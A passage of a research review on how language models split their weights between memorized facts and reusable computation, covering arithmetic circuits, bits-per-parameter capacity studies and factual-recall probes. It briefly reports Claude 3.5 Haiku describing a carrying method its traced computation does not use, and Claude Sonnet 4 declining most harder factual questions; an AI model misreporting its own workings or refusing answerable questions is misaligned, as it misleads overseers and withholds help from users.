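A model that has a procedure for working out an answer may still recall the answer from memory instead. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *MemoReason*, using the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They wrote 12 questions for each article and made ten versions of it with invented but mutually consistent names, dates and numbers. For example, if an article reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

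All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. But when models got these questions wrong, they gave the answer from the real article only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. A model that only recalled answers would have made this mistake far more often, and its accuracy would have fallen much further.

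Part of the fall in accuracy may be because unfamiliar names are harder to keep track of. Accuracy fell in all nine models, though not always significantly, even on questions whose changed answers only had to be copied from the text. It fell most, by around 10 points in most models, on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that these questions follow fewer standard patterns, which would make them harder to answer by matching a familiar type. If so, some of the models' reasoning depends on stored patterns that are broader than a fact but narrower than a general rule.

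In May 2026, The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model can't have retrieved the disproof from its training text, because nobody had found one before. However, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, traces the disproof's main ideas to earlier mathematicians.

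### Whether the computation fills the weights

None of this shows that reusable computation takes up most of a model, because a short program can do a lot. The carry rule needs only 200 rows to add numbers of any length, and the formula for a slope fits on one line. A model could answer every question in these experiments with procedures that occupied 5% of its weights, and use the other 95% for names and dates. Karpathy assumes roughly this kind of split in his idea of a cognitive core. The finding that procedures affect a large share of behaviour is also compatible with it, since one small procedure can be used in millions of answers.

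Supporters of the computation view can reply that a short program may still take up much of a network. The modular addition procedure takes a few lines to write down, yet 433 of the 512 neurons (85%) in Nanda and colleagues' network mostly follow a simple formula in one of the five frequencies. Replacing the activity of all 433 with those formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The network also had room for a table, since its roughly 227,000 weights, at 2 bits each, could hold all 12,769 answers five times over.

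The results from Cohere's models are also evidence about where a model stores procedures. Ruis and colleagues calculated influence through the MLP weights alone, so the documents that demonstrate slope calculations must affect the same layers that, on the storage view, hold facts. But their method couldn't detect changes to the attention layers, and it measures how much a document influences an answer, not how many weights the document occupies.

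Reusable computation may also consist of many small procedures instead of one short program. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found families of neurons that detect curves, each neuron tuned to a different orientation. Neurons in later layers use these to detect circles, spirals and other shapes. Olah and colleagues understood the curve detectors well enough to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. A language model could need thousands of comparable detectors for grammar, word senses, tone and the layout of computer code. Each would apply to many different texts, and together they could take up a lot of weights without storing any facts about the world.

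Both examples come from networks whose tasks require few stored facts. An image classifier doesn't need founding dates, and the modular addition network had only one rule to learn, so the procedure could spread over neurons that would otherwise have been idle. A language model also has to fit millions of facts into its weights, and training might confine the procedures to a smaller share of them. The reply shows that computation could fill most of the weights, but leaves open whether this happens in practice.

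The modular addition network is a real example of the wasteful adder imagined earlier, which used many weights but held little information. Its 3,830 memorized answers contained about 26,000 bits of information. The procedure that replaced them takes perhaps a few hundred bits to describe, but it uses most of the MLP layer.

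## The view that the weights do not divide into the two

Both views assume that each thing a model does comes from either a table or an algorithm, so that one could in principle add up the weights behind each. Some researchers doubt this, and their best example is adding two numbers. A large model has room for either method. The answers to the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 contain at most about 76,000 bits, which would fit in 38,000 weights at 2 bits each. That is a tiny fraction of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the carry rule would need even fewer weights. Three research groups have looked inside language models that answer such sums in one step, without writing out any working, and none found a plain table or the carry rule.

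### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find which parts of a model affect the answer. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced one part's output with its output on a different prompt (such as "21 + 17 ="), and measured how much the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

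They then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its value vector raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a particular remainder after division by a given number. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. No single rule gives the answer. The problem 226 − 68 satisfies several rules, and the neurons that follow them each raise the score of 158 a little, which together puts it ahead of the other numbers.

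Accuracy started at 95%. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29% on the problems that rule covers, and usually by less on other problems. The remaining rules evidently made up for much of the loss. The rules are also unreliable. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable rules on average than those it got right, but the rules promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly.

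Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it somewhere between an algorithm and memorization. The tests for telling a table from an algorithm support that placement. A rule about results between 150 and 180 affects many thousands of problems, so it isn't an independent table entry, and it can work on problems that weren't in the training text. But larger numbers would need more range rules, whereas the carry rule would work unchanged. The rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier table, either. In versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, they already explained most of the accuracy at the earliest stage when the model could add well, and the final set developed gradually. The modular addition network, by contrast, memorized its training pairs first and then switched to an algorithm.

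Narrow rules can still serve many purposes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compares the same problems written as equations, word problems and Python code in Llama-3-8B, and finds a core of neurons shared across the formats. When the model solved a problem in words or code but failed on the equation, copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer from the successful run repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. This shows that the same neurons carry the answer in every format. It is weaker evidence that they compute the answer in the same way, because activity copied from late layers may already contain the finished answer.

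### Numbers on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of a third. They reached nearly the opposite conclusion. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They first studied how the models represent a number. In GPT-J, nine quantities approximate a number's vector well. One rises steadily with the number, and the other eight give its position on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. A helix combines a steady rise with one circle, so they call this shape, which has four, a generalized helix. To check that the model relies on it, they ran a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the helix approximation of the right one. At the best layer, this raised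 the right answer's score by 7.2, while inserting the complete vector raised it by 8.3.

With numbers in this form, a model can add by adding angles, much as the modular addition network does. For 36 + 59:

| Steps round the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | The answer must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | be odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | be a multiple of 5 |
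| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | end in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | end in 95 |

As in the modular addition network, the extra circles make close answers easier to distinguish. 95 and 96 are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, but 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10 and on opposite sides of the circle of 2.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLP layers combine two helices into one, the step that would show most clearly that this is an algorithm. They also say that rotation may be one of several methods, since the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Circular representations alone are also weak evidence of an algorithm.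 *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic patterns are universal in language models' representations of numbers, but that models with similar representations can still differ fundamentally in functional structure.

### Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used another method to study the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built a substitute for the model's MLP layers from 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can recognize. The researchers traced which features activated which others on a given prompt, then checked the result by changing the activity of those features in the original model.

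Given the prompt "36+59=", the model finds the last digit and estimates the size of the sum along separate paths. On the first path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, written _6 + _9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the second, a feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. The model combines the two results and answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also describes a path of medium precision. The trace contains no step that carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method, which includes carrying.

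When they reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed correct, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments therefore support the separation into paths better than they support any exact account of what happens within a path.

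The _6 + _9 feature is the closest thing to a table entry in any of the three studies, and Lindsey and colleagues call it a lookup-table feature. But it covers 200 of the 10,000 sums, and it is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, where a table of sums would not be enough by itself. One such text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

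Ameisen and colleagues also explain why a network would need such entries in order to calculate. A feature adds up the contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature should detect that two numbers add up to 5. Call the first number's contribution p and the second's q, and let the feature be active when p + q is positive. To respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs

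p(1) + q(4) > 0 and p(2) + q(3) > 0

Adding these and rearranging the terms gives

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A single step therefore can't detect a sum in general. The network first has to respond to particular combinations and then pool them. This is a strong argument against dividing the weights, because the table entries are a necessary stage of the calculation.

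### Where the accounts conflict

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| What they describe | single neurons | the shape of number representations | features of a substitute for the MLP layers |
| Mechanism | many rules each favour some answers | rotation on four circles | separate paths for size and last digit |
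| Key result | 91% of top neurons fit a rule | the helix recovers 7.2 of 8.3 points | changing a feature changes the predicted digit |
| Main gap | people chose the types of rule | how two helices become one | tracing gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts |

Much of the disagreement comes from describing different things, either single neurons or the groups they belong to. A neuron that responds to every tenth sum fits a remainder rule, but it may also be one of several neurons that together set a position on the circle of 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons like this in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Their activity rises and falls with the sum at periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron writes to the circle for its period, and the outputs of neurons that share a period add up to a vector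 pointing to the right place on that circle. Removing all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons for hours, weekdays and months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues checked this by copying part of the model's internal state from month questions into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100. They didn't study how the model turns 14 into February, and a short table would be enough for that step.

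Some of the conflict is real, however. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for sums that begin with particular digits, which circles can't describe, and Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Researchers also disagree about reliability. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls the base-10 mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B "a truly general and reliable algorithm", while the bag of heuristics is supposed to explain why a similar model makes mistakes. These experiments can't settle the matter because they mostly use numbers that fit in one token, and an algorithm's advantage would be clearest with longer numbers.

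### Facts that take computing

Recalling a fact can combine paths in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a small 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Another starts from the name and favours basketball over football. Suppressing either path greatly weakened the answer but had much less effect on the other.

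The model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" before it can look up anything about Michael Jordan, because the names are separate tokens and each belongs to many people. A feature in the first layer recognizes the pair. Other features that contribute respond to celebrities in general, and one responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. So the model builds the key for its lookup partly from features that also serve other purposes.

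Lookups can also form a chain. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from the Dallas features to the Austin features that bypasses the Texas features. Both paths contribute to the same answer, so a single word of output may be partly memorized and partly worked out.

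More computation can also help a model recall facts that it otherwise misses. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B without search, both with and without written reasoning before the answer. The questions came from two sets of 1,000, and most asked for a single fact, so there was little to reason about. But reasoning still raised the share of questions that the models answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning didn't benefit noticeably more than simple ones.

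Gekhman and colleagues found two causes in Gemini-2.5-Flash. The first is extra computation, regardless of the text's content. They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with answering directly, this raised first-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. To test whether the reasoning mode alone explained the gain, they also used the phrase once in that mode. This helped less than the repeated phrase, which shows that length matters. But filler never matched real reasoning, and on one question set, extending it beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

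The second cause is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. The researchers extracted the facts from the reasoning and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked better than meaningless text of similar length. The model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could after receiving a list of the first nine. Wrong facts made correct answers less likely. On one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions explain part of this gap because they produce both more wrong facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

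The weights didn't change, so they must already have contained the missing facts. A test that requires immediate answers will therefore underestimate what a model stores. The looped models are consistent with this, since extra passes through their layers didn't increase the knowledge they stored per parameter. These results show that retrieval depends on computation, but they don't show that the same weights store the facts and do the computation, because a separate table with a slow search procedure could behave the same way.

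### Whether a mixture still has proportions

A model's storage and computation might be inseparable and still have measurable shares, just as seawater has a definite salinity though it has no separate salty and fresh parts.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, place questions on something like a scale from memory to reasoning. In four families of models, they subtracted the average internal vector for questions that rely on memory from the average for questions that need reasoning. The difference gives a direction, and each question's vector has a position along it. In Llama3-8B, this position had a correlation of 0.84 with another model's rating of how much reasoning the question required. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

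The scale may not measure what its ends suggest. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, repeated the test on 400 questions with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and found that a single direction separated the two kinds of question with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier given only the words in the questions reached 96%, so the direction may largely reflect vocabulary and subject. The corresponding direction also differed by about 63 degrees in a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning. Even a perfect scale of this kind would describe questions, not the weights that the dispute is about.

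Removing parts of a model gives more direct measurements, but these can't be read as shares of the whole when an answer needs several parts at once. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers using one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size. Without the first path, it has to guess among ten possible last digits and loses 90% of its correct answers. Without the second, it has to guess among about twenty numbers with the right last digit and loses 95%. Together, the two paths would account for 185% of its accuracy. Scaling these figures down to total 100% would give shares that depend as much on the scaling method as on the model.

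Counting weights has a different problem, which is that the count depends on the level of description. The _6 + _9 feature, for example, is a stored entry when viewed alone but a step in a procedure when viewed as part of the whole calculation. When Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo 2 7B to remove memorized text, the edit also damaged the model's arithmetic, as one would expect if calculation relies partly on stored entries.

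This argument works much better for arithmetic than for arbitrary facts. The founding year of a little-known library doesn't follow from any rule, and knowing it doesn't help answer other questions the way knowing 6 + 9 does. The model may need a lot of computation to find the year, and may store it in more than one place for different tasks, but the information still takes up room. Researchers can measure how much such information a model holds without first deciding which weights hold it.

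## How many bits of fact the parameters hold

Specifying a library's founding year within the last 500 years takes about 9 bits of information, since 2⁹ is 512. A language model's capacity is the most information its weights can hold, usually given in bits per parameter. If facts like the founding year fill most of a model, the number of facts it knows times the bits each one needs must come close to its capacity. Researchers measure capacity by training models on larger and larger sets of made-up data that no rule can compress, and finding the point where the amount stored stops rising.

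### Invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used short biographies of invented people, drawing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun at random. A birth date has 67,200 possible values and carries 16 bits, and an employer has 263 and carries 8. The whole biography carries 47.6 bits, an average of a little over 9 per attribute excluding the pronoun. The model has to learn the names too. If 10 million people have names drawn from 160 million possible ones, each name adds log₂(160/10) = 4 bits, so the full dataset contains about 516 million bits.

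A model gets credit for partial knowledge. If an attribute has D possible values and the model gives the right one a probability of p, it has stored

log₂(D × p) bits

If a person's birth city is one of 200, the model holds 7.6 bits about it when it is certain of the right city, 6.6 bits when it gives the right city a probability of one half, and none when it gives all 200 the same probability. Predicting filler such as "spent her early years in" adds no bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for all the people and divided by the number of parameters.

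They trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, the best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use their stored facts to answer questions about the other half. Only models at the very limit of their capacity did noticeably worse on these questions than at completing the original biographies.

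Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The result didn't depend much on where the weights were. Models without MLP layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, which fits Nichani and colleagues' proof that attention weights can store facts. But with 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture of experts with 32 experts per layer, even though the mixture used just 8.8% of its weights for each token. The looped models described earlier stored 2 bits per parameter on the same kind of biography test.

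### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704 bits. A model's predictions can be used to compress a string, and the compressed length in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model gives the string. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the string compresses to 64 bits, so the model must hold the other 640 bits.

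Morris and colleagues tried this with models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. As they added more strings, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 per parameter. The average was 3.51 for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%. The 2026 version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps 3.6. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the method to all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95.

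Real text is harder to measure because a model can predict a passage well without having stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training document that contains the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can multiply could produce the digits without remembering the document. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one that has learned from much more text:

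memorization of a passage = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

Morris and colleagues count whatever the reference model can also predict as generalization. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 40 bits specific to its training data, but if the passage takes 120 bits with the trained model, that model has memorized none.

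Models trained on a small amount of text memorized nearly all of it. As the amount of text approached the models' capacity, their predictions on new text got worse. Once it exceeded their capacity, those predictions improved quickly and the models memorized less. Morris and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that a model without room for every passage has to find what the passages have in common. When trained on the largest datasets, from which the researchers had removed duplicates, models completed passages from the training text no more often than passages they had never seen.

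The distinction between memorization and generalization here differs from the one between lookup table and algorithm. "The capital of France is Paris" appears in many documents, so the reference model has learned it too, and it counts as generalization. In this report's terms, it is still a stored association. A model could therefore memorize almost nothing by this measure and still consist mainly of table entries, as long as those entries were common knowledge.

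### Why one method gives 2 bits and the other 3.6

Training time explains part of the gap. One of Morris and colleagues' models, with 6.9 million parameters, could hold about 35,700 strings. With a dataset of that size, its training run would have shown it each string about 57,000 times, while Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact 1,000 times. When Tan and colleagues trained 16 times longer, their figure rose from 3.04 to 3.95 bits.

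But longer training doesn't always produce much more than 2 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. They looked for the smallest model that got every answer right. For datasets of 1,560 facts or more, that model held between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

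The tasks and the scoring also differ. A random string always appears in the same form, and each token helps identify the next, whereas a model has to find a fact from a name and a relation. Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall, while Morris and colleagues took the largest total that a model stored, including strings it only partly remembered. None of these experiments varies one factor at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. The 2-bit figure is more relevant to how much room facts take up because it comes from tasks that resemble factual recall.

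Basareh and colleagues also dispute that the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of weights. They found that it grows much faster when embeddings are left out. Their largest dataset contained about 700,000 bits but needed only 4,617 weights outside the embedding table. That is 152 bits for each of those weights, far more than one weight can hold, so most of the information must have been in the embedding table. The table had a row for every person or thing in the dataset and made up 99% of the model.

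Another experiment also used 9,216 facts but spread them over 144 entities instead of 9,216, which made the embedding table much smaller. The vectors then had to be about eight times as long, so the other layers grew. Counting all the weights, the model stored about 1.8 bits per parameter. A language model can't give every person and place its own row in the embedding table either, so the rule of about 2 bits per parameter remains a reasonable guide.

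### Testing what real models know

These experiments measure how much small models can hold when they have little else to learn. Incompressible Knowledge Probes, the test of factual recall described earlier, uses ordinary language models and real facts instead. Bojie Li (not the Li who co-wrote with Allen-Zhu) released it in April 2026 and has since revised it. Its 1,400 questions fall into seven levels of difficulty. A question's level depends on which of six models, ordered by size, gets it right when the next smaller one doesn't. The top level contains the questions that all six get wrong. Some questions ask for founding years, and many of the harder ones ask what a little-known computer scientist works on.

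Across the 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points (R² = 0.910). Li also measured how recall changed over time. On reasoning benchmarks, performance for a given size doubles roughly every 3.5 months. If factual recall improved at that rate, accuracy on these questions would rise by 1.29 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

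Li explains this by dividing a model's parameters into three groups:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

Li assumes that a model's parameters divide into three groups, one for facts, one for procedures such as reasoning, and one for language itself. On this account, newer models use the parameters for procedures and language more efficiently, but facts can't be compressed. Li doesn't measure the size of any group.

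The equation also raises a problem for its own explanation. If procedures now need fewer parameters, a newer model of the same size should have room for more facts and recall them better. Perhaps procedures never took up much room, or new skills used the freed space. Or perhaps recall is limited by how rarely the training text repeats obscure facts, rather than by space. Li's results give some support to this last explanation. Among well-known institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time, presumably because text about a famous bridge usually gives its name and seldom the year it opened. But a model that had run out of space would also retain frequently repeated facts best, so space could still be the limit.

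In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two researchers checked the original version of the work. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, and the code then raised negative scores at each level to zero, although the original paper said it didn't. This helped small models most, because they guess more. The researchers also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the method's size estimate for GPT-5.5, whose real size is secret, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

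Li accepted much of this and replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. The figures above come from the revised version, which drops the penalty, leaves out 89 questions and gives ranges instead of single estimates.

The finding of no improvement over time held up in every check the critics ran. The finding that total parameters predict better than active ones in mixtures of experts (R² of 0.67 against 0.41) is less certain. Most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R² by itself. In the original data, predictions from total parameters were typically off by a factor of 1.49 and predictions from active parameters by a factor of 1.69, a much smaller difference than the one in R². Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment is better evidence that inactive experts hold facts.

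Some models also hold more facts than their scores show, because they decline to answer many questions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but at one of the harder levels Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%.

### An estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters

We can now estimate how much of a model's capacity its facts take up:

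share of capacity = (facts known × bits per fact) / (parameters × bits per parameter)

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Ten bits per fact is a reasonable starting estimate, since a founding year and the average attribute in the invented biographies each take about 9.

The number of facts a model knows is the hardest part to estimate. Knowledge graphs, databases that record each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, give a sense of scale. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, tested models on a graph of more than 10 million facts derived from Wikipedia. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) uses the 46 million facts left after filtering Wikidata, a database related to Wikipedia. *FactNet* (2026) has 1.55 billion facts, with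 duplicates merged.

These figures count facts that exist, and a model may not hold them all. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-4.1 for every fact it could give about one subject after another, and collected 100 million statements. That isn't a full count either, because the researchers stopped at 100 million arbitrarily, according to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025). *GPTKB Studio* (2026) adds that such methods find only part of what a model holds and that some of the statements are false. A false statement might be a stored error or a guess made on the spot, and a guess takes up no storage. GPT-4.1 is also much larger than 7 billion parameters. Li's method gives an estimate of 0.7 to 7 trillion.

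If our model knows 50 million facts, they contain 500 million bits, or 3.6% of its capacity. The table shows how this percentage changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Facts known | Bits per fact | Bits per parameter | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million | 10 | 2 | 3.6% |
| Fewer facts | 10 million | 10 | 2 | 0.7% |
| More facts | 100 million | 10 | 2 | 7.1% |
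| Every fact in *FactNet* | 1.55 billion | 10 | 2 | 111% |
| Answers easy to guess | 50 million | 5 | 2 | 1.8% |
| A million equally likely answers | 50 million | 20 | 2 | 7.1% |
| 100 exposures per fact | 50 million | 10 | 1 | 7.1% |
| Capacity for random strings | 50 million | 10 | 3.6 | 2.0% |
| All three set low | 10 million | 5 | 3.6 | 0.2% |
| All three set high | 100 million | 20 | 1 | 29% |

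The result ranges from 0.2% to 29% without extreme assumptions, so 3.6% is only a rough estimate. But for facts to fill half of the capacity at 10 bits each, the model would have to store 700 million of them, seven times as many as Hu and colleagues collected from GPT-4.1.

The calculation also depends on three assumptions that the table doesn't vary. It treats the facts as independent, but knowing that someone was mayor of Lyon makes it easy to guess their nationality, so the true share would be smaller. It leaves out the bits needed to learn the names, which would make the share larger. It also assumes that a rule measured on models of up to 500 million parameters still holds at 7 billion.

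The estimate's main limitation is that it covers only facts of the kind found in a knowledge graph. A lookup table in a language model could also contain quotations, set phrases, spellings, translations, the names of software functions and the words that tend to follow other words. These could take up far more room than encyclopedic facts. OLMo 2 7B's vocabulary has about 10 billion ordered pairs of tokens, so a table with a single bit for each pair would fill about 70% of the capacity of a model this size. No model needs the full table, since most pairs hardly ever occur. But its size shows that a low estimate for encyclopedic facts doesn't rule out the storage view, provided its supporters count a much wider range of associations as entries.

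Allen-Zhu and Li reach a seemingly different conclusion, that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. They estimate that these sources have 20.5 billion words and believe that the knowledge in them comes to less than 14 billion bits. Their conclusion is about capacity, though, and an actual model of this size is trained on Wikipedia mixed with an enormous amount of other text. It wrongly answers many questions that Wikipedia covers.

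### Capacity and use

A model's capacity limits how much it can store but doesn't tell us how much it has stored. The capacity experiments measure this limit by training models on random data until they can't store any more. In ordinary training, facts compete with other things for the weights, and the training method affects how much of the capacity the model uses.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing useful biographies with junk, so that seven of every eight training tokens described people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge per parameter as it did without the junk. The model learned almost none of the junk, but the junk slowed learning and left most of the capacity unused. When each useful passage began with a special marker, as a Wikipedia article might begin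 with its web address, the model stored half as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk.

If the same happened in a real model, its facts might take up only a few percent of the measured capacity and still be all that training managed to store. Much of the capacity would then be empty, so we couldn't assume that algorithms filled the part not used by facts.

Two models can also perform equally well while storing different amounts of information. Tan and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, to do three-digit addition. They trained one adapter on correct answers to copy and another with a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. At the same accuracy, the adapter trained by copying had stored about three times as much information specific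 to its training examples as the other, although both had the same number of weights.

A small share of the capacity also doesn't imply a small share of the weights. If our model packed its 500 million bits of fact as tightly as the experiments allow, the facts would need 250 million parameters, or 3.6% of the total. If it stored them at a tenth of a bit per parameter, perhaps because it keeps several copies or spreads each fact widely, they would involve 5 billion parameters, or 71%, though those parameters might do other work as well. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that removing the last layer of a model close to full capacity can destroy much more than that layer's proportional share of the knowledge, which suggests that facts are spread out in this way.

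## Whether individual facts can be located in the weights

In a printed phone directory, each person's number has its own line, and correcting that line doesn't change anyone else's number. If a language model stored facts this way, researchers could find the weights that hold each fact and count them to measure how much of the model is a lookup table.

People who say that a model stores a fact in a certain layer may mean that someone can write the fact there by changing the weights, that the model reads the fact from there when it answers, or that the fact is stored only there. Only the third claim would give the fact an address, like a line in a directory, but early work often treated evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

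### Finding where a model reads a fact

Researchers developed the best-known methods in 2021 and 2022, on models that are now small and old. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save the vector at every position and layer. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the third, they add the noise again but restore one saved vector, at one position and one layer, before the model computes the later layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information about the fact.

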